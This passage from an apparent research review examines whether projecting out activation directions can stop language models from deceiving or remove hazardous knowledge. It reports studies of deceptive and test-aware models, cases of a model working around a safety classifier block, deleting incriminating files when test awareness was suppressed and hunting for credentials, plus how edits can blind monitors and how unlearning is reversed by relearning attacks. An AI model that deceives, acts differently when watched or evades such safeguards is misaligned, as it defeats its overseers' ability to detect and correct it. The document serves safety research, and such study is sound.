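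A direction that works for steering can be the wrong one to delete. Suppose an activation is (a, b), and the output depends only on a. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 1) has the same effect on the output, since each adds 1 to a. But projecting out (1, 0) gives (0, b), so the output no longer depends on a, while projecting out (1, 1) gives ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2), so the output still depends on a and now depends on b as well.

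Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including formality and truthfulness. They added random vectors perpendicular to each steering vector and rated the resulting text with automatic classifiers. The ratings changed by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. They also compared steering vectors from two extraction methods. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the ratings differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

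These results are weaker than they seem because they compare one steered text with another, so two vectors that both had little effect would also produce similar ratings. That plausibly explains the similar ratings for vectors that point in largely opposite directions. The classifiers also missed differences in the output. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector changed the model's raw scores for the next token 54% to 105% as much as steering itself had.

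Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimate that about 94% of the dimensions in Llama's activations have no effect on meaning. They base this on how activations varied over 200 prompts, but 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions, even if the model uses the other 3,897. An edit along a direction in which activations rarely vary may also have a large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not confirm that these directions have no effect on the output.

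Their algebra is still correct for any direction that the output ignores, and their experiments show that ratings of a single trait can miss large differences between interventions. Even after a successful steering experiment, researchers should therefore test the deletion itself and measure its effect on the full range of output probabilities before relying on a projection.

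## Can projection stop a model from deceiving?

There is little evidence that projection can stop a model that has already been trained from deceiving. In one direct test on GPT-2, a small model, projecting out a deception direction raised the average number of true answers from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20. Projection has worked better during training. In one model that learned to write insecure code, projection made the misaligned behaviour that usually comes with such training 18 times rarer.

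### Hiding deception is easier than stopping it

Developers might project out a deception direction to hide deception from a probe, to remove the model's representation of it, or to change the model's output. Only a change in output protects users directly. A concept can survive in a form that linear probes miss, as sycophancy did in Mistral-7B after LEACE. Even when an edit removes something the model was using, self-repair can keep the output the same.

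Suppose the component of an activation along a deception direction is 3 when a model lies and 1 when it is honest, and a monitor raises an alarm above 2. Steering subtracts the same amount from this component in every activation. Subtracting 2 changes the values to 1 and −1, so the alarm no longer goes off, but a new probe can still distinguish lies from honest answers because the values still differ by 2. Projection sets both values to the same number, so no probe can use this component to distinguish them. Neither calculation shows whether the model still lies, because that depends on what the later layers do with the activation.

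Most experiments on deception use steering. They can show that a direction affects a model's output, but not that projecting out that direction would remove the concept.

### What counts as deception?

A projection can only target what was labeled "deceptive", and researchers have used that label for very different things. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) asked models to argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and counted the arguments for wrong answers as deceptive. A debater assigned the weaker side does the same without deceiving anyone, and the paper acknowledges that its prompts may not capture true deception. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) mostly used role-play, telling the model to stay in character in a story where a true fact was false.

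In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) gave a model a random string, told it to keep the string hidden, and then asked for it. They counted any reply that didn't reveal the string as deceptive, even an open refusal to share it.

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, tested models in five situations that reward deception, such as bluffing in a card game or selling a used car with hidden defects, without telling them to deceive. They labelled each reply by comparing it with the facts of the situation. This setup comes closest to what safety researchers worry about, but the labelling method can still count an error as a lie. For example, in a maze situation where a guide earns money for each instruction, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive.

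Directions that researchers find inside a model can be just as ambiguous. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.5, it used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into millions of features, each with its own direction. One feature responded to scams and false identities, but also to a harmless exercise in which a user asked the model to play a human character. Another, which Anthropic labelled as holding back one's true thoughts, became active when the model silently ignored made-up news stories planted in its search results. The model had taken the stories for an attempt to manipulate it, and much of its training against such attacks is meant to teach it not to mention them. Projecting out these directions might therefore impair role-play and discretion as well as deception.

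### Does deception occupy a hundred directions?

Boxo and colleagues studied six models built on Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, including two DeepSeek versions trained to reason step by step. The abstract also mentions Llama models, but the methods section lists only these six. The questions came from MMLU, a standard exam for language models, and covered subjects such as philosophy, marketing and nutrition. The researchers filtered out arguments that did not follow the instructions, then trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token.

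The probes did no better than chance in the smallest models. Their accuracy was 70% to 80% in the larger ordinary models and more than 90% in the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Accuracy was highest about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The larger models also produced clearer examples. An evaluator classified 79.2% of Qwen 14B's responses as deceptive, compared with 66.5% of Qwen 1.5B's. If the filter missed weak examples, this difference in the data may explain some of the rise in accuracy with model size.

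Boxo and colleagues used INLP to count the directions that carry this information. New probes fell to chance accuracy after about 20 rounds in Qwen 3B, but only after nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B.

This shows that deleting one probe's direction does not hide deception, because the next probe finds another direction that reveals it. The number of INLP rounds depends on how far each probe's direction tilts away from the difference between the class averages, so a count near 100 doesn't show that the model stores deception in 100 separate ways. Larger models have more numbers in each activation, which leaves more room for such tilts, so the rise from 20 to nearly 100 rounds may be due more to the size of the activations than to how the models represent deception.

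A better test of redundancy would project out the difference of averages and then train and test new probes on other arguments. If those probes did little better than chance, one direction would have been enough. That result still would not show whether the model uses the direction. The study reports how the probes performed after each round but not whether the edits changed what the models wrote.

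### A readable direction that did not change the answers

Nyoma tested both whether a probe could detect lies and whether a direction could change them. For the detection test, Nyoma collected lies and honest answers about 24 facts from three families of small models. Activations from different families are not directly comparable, so Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. Probes trained on one family and tested on another had an average AUC of 0.93.

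The probes may have partly detected the role-play instructions, since the honest prompts were short, direct questions. When probes were trained on role-play lies and tested on lies from a bluffing game, or vice versa, the average AUC between model families was 0.82. The probes may also have detected prompt length. After Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, but the AUC from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The padding may have distorted Phi-3's activations, so it isn't clear what the original probes detected in that model.

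For the steering test, Nyoma used a different direction from the one that scored 0.93. It was the average difference between lying and honest activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and steering with it did not change the answers.

Adding the direction to honest activations produced lies in 0 of 8 test answers when Nyoma counted only specific, plausible false answers. An earlier, looser count had treated all eight as lies because none contained the correct word, but the model was writing things like "Harmony" instead of "Mercury". Moderate steering made the model say it wasn't sure. Subtracting the direction when the model was lying restored the truth in 0 of 8 cases.

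Nyoma concludes that deception in these models can be detected in their activations but not controlled by editing them. Eight facts are too few to settle that, since a method that worked 30% of the time would still fail on all eight about 6% of the time. The prompt also still included an instruction to lie, which the model may have followed using information outside the chosen direction.

The GPT-2 result, from the same paper, is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. Nyoma trained GPT-2 small to answer correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word, and then to answer incorrectly. On 20 new questions with the trigger, steering towards honesty and projecting out the direction each raised the average number of correct answers over three runs from 7.7 to 10.0. Half the answers were still wrong, and Nyoma does not report a comparison with a random direction.

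### Edits that did change deceptive answers

Merrill and Srivastava looked for the point in a model's written reasoning where deception becomes much more likely. They cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, generated 50 continuations and measured the share that ended in deception. If adding the next sentence raised that share by more than 30 percentage points, they called it a commitment. Such sentences typically came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning, although many deceptive responses had no such jump.

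They then ranked the model's attention heads by how much each contributed to the deceptive sentence. While the model processed that sentence, they replaced the most important heads' outputs with those heads' outputs on an honest alternative that followed the same text. They chose the heads using only the card game and needed 0.8% to 8.3% of all heads, depending on the model. The replacement made the deceptive sentence 31% to 77% less likely in the other four situations. Replacing random heads usually had an effect of less than 15%. A lower probability for one sentence doesn't prove that the model would have been honest, because it could have expressed the same deception in other words.

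Merrill and Srivastava therefore also let one model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, write freely while they steered 32 of its attention heads towards honesty. The model continued 50 partly written responses that were likely to end in deception, and steering lowered the rate of deception from 63.0% to 51.9%. They steered only the first 50 tokens, so the model could still turn to deception later, and steering for longer might lower the rate further.

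Their results also suggest that unprompted deception is harder to detect from activations than role-played deception. In a situation it had not seen in training, the classifier predicted commitment to deception from final-layer activations with an AUC of only 0.65 to 0.71. This is harder than recognising a finished lie, but closer to what a monitor would have to do to intervene in time.

Lim and colleagues reported the largest effect. They studied Qwen3-4B using transcoders, networks that imitate a model's MLPs with features that people can interpret. When they reversed the ten deception features that appeared most often, the model revealed the string in every case where it had previously withheld it. Amplifying those features made the model hide the string in only 21% of the cases where it had previously revealed it.

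The edit was much stronger than a projection. If a feature has strength a, projection would set it to zero, but Lim and colleagues subtracted 5a, leaving it at −4a. Amplifying the features also made the model reveal the string in half of the cases where it had withheld it, so some of the effect may come from disrupting the model rather than removing deception. Lim and colleagues drew both these features and their comparison features from a list of features that flipped an answer when steered, so the experiment doesn't show what an equally strong edit to unrelated features would do.

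| Study | What counted as deceptive | Edit | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyoma, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Lying in a role-play | Subtract one direction | 8 facts | No answers became true |
| Nyoma, GPT-2 small | Wrong answers after a trigger word | Project out one direction | 20 facts, 3 runs | Correct answers rose from 7.7 to 10.0 |
| Lim and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Not revealing a secret string | Reverse ten features | 100 prompts | All withheld strings revealed |
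| Merrill and Srivastava, Qwen 7B | Unprompted deception for gain | Steer 32 attention heads | 50 partly written responses | Deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9% |

The two studies with clearer effects chose what to edit by its influence on the output, while Nyoma chose a direction that separated lies from honest answers. This may explain much of the difference, because directions that reveal a concept often have little effect on the output. Merrill and Srivastava's evidence is the most convincing of the three because they selected heads in one situation and tested them in others.

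Removal worked better than addition in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026), as it did in Lim and colleagues' experiment. The paper examined models from four families after training on insecure code. One side effect of this training was code in replies to prompts unrelated to coding. Subtracting a misalignment direction strongly reduced this, but adding the direction to the original models had little effect. A direction may be necessary for a behaviour but not sufficient, in which case removing it would stop the behaviour even though adding it would not produce it. Nyoma's failure to create lies by adding a direction therefore matters little for projection, and the failure to stop them by subtracting it is more relevant.

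### Projecting during training

Models that learn to write code with security flaws often start to answer unrelated questions harmfully, for example by encouraging a user to self-harm. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) used projection to prevent it without changing the training data.

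The method, CAFT, has three steps:

1. Find directions for unwanted concepts. One way is to train a model normally, compare its activations with those of the original model, and find the directions in which the differences vary most. Researchers then read the texts that score highest and lowest on each direction and pick out those related to things like violence, crime or secrecy.
2. Train the original model again on the same data, projecting out the chosen directions throughout.
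3. Stop projecting when training ends, and use the model normally.

The projection affects learning as well as the activations. Training adjusts a model by using the gradient, which records how a small change in each number would alter the loss. If g is the gradient for the edited activation, then the gradient for the activation before the edit is

g − (g·v)v,

where v is the direction, with length one. This has no component along v, so training gets no signal through the edited activation that a change along v would help. The layers after the edit also receive no variation along v, so they cannot learn to respond to it. The model has to learn the task in some other way.

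CAFT made misaligned answers 18 times rarer in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 times rarer in Mistral-Small-24B, while both models still learned to write insecure code. At the same level of insecure code, they were much less misaligned than models trained on fewer examples, so reduced learning alone does not explain the improvement. Projecting out directions that researchers had selected by reading examples worked better than projecting out random directions or the directions that explained the most variation.

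CAFT also helped when training data contained misleading patterns. In one task, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, but in every training example that pronoun's gender also matched a stereotype about the person's profession. Normally trained models relied on the stereotype and failed when the researchers reversed it. In some cases on this and similar tasks, CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100%. It failed on a task where the model had to distinguish two related grammatical concepts, because the researchers could not find separate directions for them.

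These results are the strongest evidence for using projection against deception. Preventing a model from learning to rely on a direction is easier than removing that direction once later layers depend on it. CAFT changed answers to questions outside the training data, preserved the skill the researchers wanted to teach, and required no edits after training. It could be especially useful for a model that behaves well in every test but badly once deployed, because developers would have no examples of bad behaviour to train against.

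But kh4dien and colleagues did not test CAFT on such a model, or on deception specifically. They warn that the projected directions may be "leaky", so a model could learn the unwanted concept in another form, or learn a different, unanticipated unwanted behavior. In a comment on their post, Kei pointed out that persona vector researchers had got similar results by adding unwanted directions during training, so that the model did not need to learn them. If both approaches work, the benefit may come from removing the training pressure to learn a concept, which does not require deleting it.

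### Suppressing the recognition of tests

A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test misleads developers about how it will act later. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to write code differently during tests, then added a steering vector that made it write as if it were deployed. They knew how the model was supposed to behave in deployment, so they could check that the method worked. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) showed that steering test awareness can also affect whether models comply with harmful requests.

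Developers don't have such an answer key for ordinary models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 invented scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model never misbehaved, and more than 80% of the time it said it might be in a test. Anthropic then suppressed 14 directions linked to tests, fiction or simulation, and in each case the model mentioned tests less often. Misbehaviour rose to between 1% and 5% for many directions and to 8–9% at most, but stayed at zero for others. Suppressing ten random features never caused any misbehaviour.

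In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete incriminating files. After Anthropic suppressed a direction representing the concept of being tested, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files without comment. The original refusal had not mentioned a test, so the direction may have influenced the model without showing in its text. The edit may also have weakened the model's reasoning.

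Misbehaviour rose by a few percentage points in scenarios about sabotaging research but did not rise in scenarios about financial crime. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive to the same edits. Anthropic adds that strategic deception is not needed to explain these results, because recognising a test might remind a model of its ethical principles.

The effects were weaker in later models. In Claude Opus 4.5, suppressing test awareness increased misbehaviour only slightly in a few settings, and random features sometimes had similar effects. In one evaluation, a developer instructed the model to mislead users. Some of the edits made the model less likely to tell users about those instructions, but others made it behave better. Anthropic therefore gave these changes little weight.

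Anthropic suppressed three directions in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. One came from comparing descriptions of agents that act differently when watched, which is a form of deception, with descriptions of agents that don't. Suppressing any of the three moderately increased average misbehaviour in automated audits. The largest increase was in cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Deception changed little, and even after the edits no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The direction derived from those descriptions may have represented being watched more than the intention to deceive. If so, suppressing it would have removed a reason to behave well.

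In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test much more often than earlier models, but that this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. The suppression tests show that directions for recognising a test can influence behaviour, but only in some models and situations. All of these tests used steering, so projecting out the same directions might have different effects.

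### When an edit blinds the monitor

Removing a deception direction can make a model harder to supervise without making it more honest. Anthropic describes a session in which a safety classifier stopped Claude Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned to work around it by having the user add the setting later. The plan did not mention concealment, but features related to evasion and secrecy were active while the model wrote it. Other activation evidence suggested that the model saw the workaround as legitimate.

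A monitor that read those features could have flagged the plan. If Anthropic had projected out the features' directions, the monitor would have detected nothing, and the model might still have planned the workaround. Representing an action as wrong does not always prevent it: according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while its activations indicated that it represented them as transgressive.

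Such a representation may even inhibit misbehaviour. When Anthropic strongly amplified a feature for unsafe code in Claude Mythos Preview, the model stopped searching for login credentials it was not supposed to have and explicitly refused to continue. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, but the model then went about its task normally. A developer who knew only that the feature was active during misbehaviour could not have predicted both results.

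Developers can still monitor a direction they project out if they record the component along it first. This works less well if they edit many layers, because each edit changes the activations available to monitors at later layers. It does not work at all for a model trained with CAFT that has learned to misbehave through other directions. The finished model runs without the projection, so there is no removed component to record, and a monitor built for the original directions may not detect the misbehavior.

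Losing an internal monitor matters more if the model's written reasoning is also unreliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling the content of its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. The model is also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows instructions to assert minor falsehoods. Before relying on a projection, developers would have to put the edited model in situations where the original deceives and check its statements against the facts, as Merrill and Srivastava did, even if no probe still detects deception.

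## Can projection remove hazardous knowledge?

Projection can make a model much worse at answering questions about a subject, but there is little evidence that it removes the facts. In the closest test so far, researchers removed dozens of directions from the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its accuracy on questions about the chosen subjects, such as uranium and Harry Potter, fell from 84% to 44%, compared with 25% for guessing. Other methods reduce accuracy to the guessing level, but most of the lost accuracy usually returns after further training.

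### Why facts are harder to remove than a label

A label such as "deceptive" or "honest" adds at most one bit of information to each example, but knowledge of virology consists of thousands of separate facts. The weights always store these facts, but each one affects the activations only when it is relevant to the text. A direction that distinguishes texts about virology from other texts may represent only the topic, not the facts.

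*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* adopts a common interpretation of MLPs, in which the input weights are keys that detect patterns and the output weights are values that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Suppose an activation contains a number t, which is 1 in texts about virology and 0 elsewhere, and a number q, which is 1 when the text contains one particular question and 0 otherwise. A neuron computes t + q − 1.5 and outputs the result if it is positive. When both numbers are 1, the neuron outputs 0.5, and its output weights add the answer to the residual stream.

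Projecting out t leaves the neuron with a net input of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it outputs zero and the model can't answer. But the neuron's output weights still contain the answer. If a thousand neurons depend on t in this way, training that restores t brings back all thousand answers, including ones that weren't in the new training data.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, therefore defined removal by what the weights contain. Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, removal requires

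I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Apart from the randomness of training, the weights after unlearning would be the same if the other answer had been the true one. A probe can't test this because its input is activations, not weights.

### Writing a projection into the weights

Developers can make a projection permanent by editing the weights. Suppose part of a layer receives an input a and adds Wa + c to the residual stream, where W is a matrix and c a constant vector. Projecting out a direction v of length one gives

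(I − vvᵀ)(Wa + c) = W′a + c′,

with W′ = W − vvᵀW and c′ = c − vvᵀc. Replacing W and c with W′ and c′ therefore has the same effect as projecting the output each time. With v = (0.6, 0.8), a neuron that used to write (5, 5) now writes (0.8, −0.6), as in the first example of a projection. If the neuron is twice as active, it writes (1.6, −1.2), which is also what the projection would have produced.

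To remove the component along v everywhere, developers have to edit every matrix that writes to the stream, including the token embeddings, which start the running sum. No term in the sum then has a component along v, so the sum has none either. The edited model gives the same outputs as the original with a projection after every step. This works only for a fixed direction. MANCE chooses a new direction for each activation, so no single matrix can reproduce it.

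Building the projection into the weights means it doesn't have to be applied each time the model runs. But this removes no more knowledge than projecting the activations does, since the two models behave identically. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, warns that editing activations while a model runs may suppress its outputs and leave the underlying representation intact. The same applies to a projection in the weights. Further training can also change the edited weights W′ so that they write along v again.

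### Erasing a subject from the embeddings

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, from June 2026, tested this kind of edit on 18 subjects. For each subject, the researchers ran 300 sentences about it and 300 neutral ones through a model and broke the MLP activations into features, each a small group of neurons. They found an average of 28 candidate features per subject across Gemma-2-2B's layers and 90 across Llama-3.1-8B's. They then edited the input and output weights of the neurons in these features by subtracting the directions that the neurons read and write.

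This baseline is close to a projection but can be stronger. The researchers multiplied each subtraction by 1, 4, 7 or 10, whichever worked best. A factor of 1 gives an exact projection, and larger factors reverse the component.

Their main proposal addresses a gap in earlier methods, which edited mostly MLPs. Token embeddings also hold knowledge. For example, the embeddings of "Hogwarts" and "Dumbledore" share a direction related to Harry Potter. If that information still enters the model whenever the words appear, the model may relearn the rest more easily. The new method, EMBER, edits the embeddings in three steps:

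1. Express the embeddings of all tokens in the 600 sentences as weighted sums of shared features. For each feature, keep only the 1% of tokens with the largest weights.
2. Select features whose average weight is more than twice as large for tokens found only in the subject's sentences as for tokens found only in the neutral ones. Have a language model check that they match the subject.
3. For tokens found only in the subject's sentences, subtract δ times the contribution of the selected features.

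EMBER subtracts an estimated contribution, multiplied by δ, from a few token embeddings (at most 86 in Gemma and 174 in Llama), whereas a projection sets a component to zero for every token. In tests with δ up to 200, erasure in Llama stopped improving only at about 50 to 100. At δ = 50, a contribution of 1 becomes −49, so the edit pushes the embedding far in the opposite direction. The choice of direction still matters, because EMBER alone lowered Llama's accuracy on the subjects from 84.4% to 45.8%, while adding random noise to the same embeddings lowered it only to 76.9%.

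The researchers also trained the edited models on text that covered each subject but did not directly answer the test questions. The table shows Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions for five of the subjects, averaged over five runs. CRISP trains a model to suppress features that a sparse autoencoder has linked to the subject. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes activations towards a random vector.

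| Method | Subject | Subject after further training | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER alone | 40.8% | 52.6% | 84.2% | 63.2% |
| Direction removal | 45.0% | 54.2% | 74.0% | 60.2% |
| Direction removal + EMBER | 31.9% | 40.8% | 76.5% | 62.0% |
| CRISP | 32.6% | 74.2% | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.1% | 50.2% | 76.5% | 59.8% |
| RMU | 23.0% | 67.9% | 75.5% | 62.4% |
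| RMU + EMBER | 22.7% | 44.8% | 76.3% | 62.1% |

Further training restored 45 percentage points of accuracy after RMU alone, which had seemed to erase the subjects completely. It restored only 9 points after direction removal, which had left much more accuracy in place. Measured against the unedited model's average over all 18 subjects, further training restored about three-quarters of the accuracy lost to RMU and about a quarter of that lost to direction removal. Direction removal was therefore less complete but more durable, and adding EMBER made it both more complete and more durable. Over all 18 subjects, the combination scored 29% before further training and 35% after it.

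All the methods also damaged related knowledge, on which the unedited model averaged 92.4% across the 18 subjects. EMBER used alone did the least damage. Its side effects on ordinary text depended on how closely a word was tied to the subject. After the researchers erased Valentine's Day from Llama with the combined method, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic film.

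Multiple-choice questions revealed knowledge that written answers did not, so a developer who checked only written answers would have missed most of what remained. After direction removal, Llama answered 10.7% of open questions correctly but chose the right option in 43.8% of multiple-choice questions. For eight of the subjects, the researchers tuned the edit on open questions, and Llama then scored 10.0% on open questions and 65.3% on multiple-choice questions.

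These subjects came from Wikipedia, and the test questions did not cover the specialised knowledge needed to build a weapon. The edits covered only English tokens, so the same subject may remain accessible in other languages. In models that store output embeddings separately, EMBER leaves them unchanged. These embeddings turn the last activation into scores for the next token, and early attempts to edit them severely damaged the model's text.

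### RMU and the first test on hazardous knowledge

Researchers designed RMU specifically to remove hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, and experts removed any that were too sensitive to publish.

RMU trains the model with two aims:

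loss = ‖h − cu‖² on hazardous text + α‖h − h₀‖² on ordinary text.

Here h is the current activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activation, u is a random vector, and c and α are constants. The first term pushes activations for hazardous text towards the same random vector, and the second keeps other activations as they were. An early version, CUT, instead shifted activations by the difference between the activations for the prompts "You are a novice" and "You are an expert" for topics such as bioterrorism.

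This removes much more information at the chosen layer than a projection does. If the first term reached zero, every hazardous token would have the same activation there, and no probe of any kind could tell them apart. But Li and colleagues updated only three layers, so any facts stored in the other layers' weights would remain.

In the first results, the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on biosecurity and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. Its accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although it also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Linear probes at every layer did only slightly better than guessing, which Li and colleagues took as evidence that the method did more than hide the knowledge.

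Deeb and Roger point out that carefully written prompts could still get RMU models to reveal the information, even though probes had failed to find it. This fits the difference between disrupting activations and removing knowledge from the weights. RMU disrupts the activations through which the model would normally retrieve a fact, so a probe finds little, but another prompt may avoid the disruption.

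### Did unlearning remove the facts or hide them?

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights, using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of historical events. They made the model unlearn all of the facts, then trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. If the weights no longer held the remaining facts, this training should not have restored them.

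The tests covered three unlearning methods: RMU, reversing ordinary training on the unwanted facts, and training on wrong answers. With all three, accuracy on facts the model had learned in its original training returned to at least 88% of the original model's level. Much of the knowledge of historical dates came back even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on facts the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%.

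The 88% slightly overstates the recovery, because a model would get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, where guessing averages 25%, 88% of its score would be 53%. The unlearned model would then have regained 28 of the 35 points above guessing, or about 80%.

Deeb and Roger checked the test in two ways. First, they took a model that had never seen a set of random birthdays and trained it on some of them. It scored at most 31.2% on the others, so the training taught it little about the facts it was tested on. Second, they deliberately built a model with hidden knowledge. They taught it birthdays through the first half of its layers, then suppressed them through the second half. The suppression lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and further training brought it back to 83%.

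For facts that the researchers had recently taught the model, however, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, which is close to guessing. Tests that teach a model invented facts and then remove them can therefore make unlearning look more reliable than it is for knowledge from the original training. The recovery test could also miss remaining knowledge if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because training on some facts might not reveal the others.

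### Later methods still lose much of their effect

Newer evaluations mostly agree with Deeb and Roger. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods on hazardous biochemical knowledge and found that none prevented relearning. According to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), methods related to RMU have this weakness whichever vector they push activations towards, and accuracy often returns almost to its original level. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites an earlier evaluation which concluded that unlearning mainly obscures knowledge and is no more robust than training a model to refuse. In *BLADE* (2026), further training weakened the unlearning achieved by both the new method and its closest competitor, even on invented facts, which should be easier to remove.

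Some of the accuracy that returns may reflect better guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biosecurity questions in the WMDP benchmark. A model could relearn such tricks without recovering any biology. But answer length can't explain why accuracy on the dates of historical events returned, since every year has the same number of digits.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why unlearning is so easy to reverse. They divided activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning changed mainly the few directions with the most variation, and further training often reversed more than 90% of those changes. In a simplified model of training, the share recovered along a direction is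 about

1 − exp(−kσ²T),

where σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the amount of further training and k is a constant. When a high-variance direction has recovered 90%, a direction with a hundredth of its variance has recovered only about 2%. If this applies to concept erasure too, a projection along a direction with high variance would be among the easiest edits to undo.

Xiao and colleagues therefore used projection to design the unlearning itself. Their method, MCU, projects the high-variance directions out of the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that training concentrates on the remaining directions. An older technique, CIR, projects similar directions out of the gradients. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The model originally scored 57.6% on these questions and 65.1% on general knowledge. MLP Breaking pushes MLP outputs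 to be at right angles to the original outputs.

| Method | After unlearning | After further training | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The last row is the most encouraging result for unlearning, because further training left the model only 7 points above guessing and its general knowledge was almost intact. Without CIR, however, MCU lowered RMU's score after further training only from 54.6% to 53.9%. The formula predicts that recovery along low-variance directions slows but does not stop, although Xiao and colleagues argue separately that even unlimited training would not reliably restore them. An attacker with more time or better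 data might still recover more than their test did.

### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

Filtering hazardous facts out of the training data could make it unnecessary to remove them from the model later. Deeb and Roger considered it impractical to filter the data and train again, which is a fair objection for an existing model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) showed that filtering adds little compute when training a new model.

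O'Brien and colleagues first searched each document for terms associated with biological threats. Documents with at least two such terms went to a small classifier, which determined whether to exclude them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data.

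The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. That was more than ten times what existing defences added after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The same study compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model to turn its activations for harmful text at right angles to the original ones. Much like LEACE, circuit breaking aims to erase all linearly encoded information about such text. It worked about as well as filtering in ordinary tests but quickly stopped working after further training, even on unrelated text. Training on unrelated text did not change the filtered models' scores on biological threats.

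Filtering has a different weakness. The filtered models could still use the answer when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing it. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no model withstood further training combined with information supplied in the prompt. The models were also small, and a more capable one might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

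### Giving a concept a known place

Another approach lets the model learn a concept but controls where the model represents it. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained small networks to compress colours into four or five numbers and reconstruct the colours from them. During training, they pulled the representations of examples labelled "red" towards the axis for the first number. They needed about 83 labelled examples out of 96,064.

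They could then suppress red by projecting out its direction, without having to search for that direction first. The error in rebuilding pure red rose from 0 to 0.28, while the errors for the other six colours they reported stayed at zero. Permanently deleting the first number damaged cyan as much as red, because the two colours are opposites and the network used that number for both. An exact projection should also have damaged cyan, but the formula in the appendix changes only activations that point towards red.

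Fraser and Wielopolski trained another set of networks to make permanent deletion selective. They first pushed every colour away from the reserved number, then pulled red towards it. In the most selective of 60 training runs, deleting the number raised the error for red to 0.34 and left the other colours unchanged. Deletion worked less cleanly in some of the other runs.

Even in this tiny network, Fraser and Wielopolski expect the deleted concept to leave a lasting and possibly detectable imprint on the remaining dimensions. They warn that such traces could help someone recover the concept.

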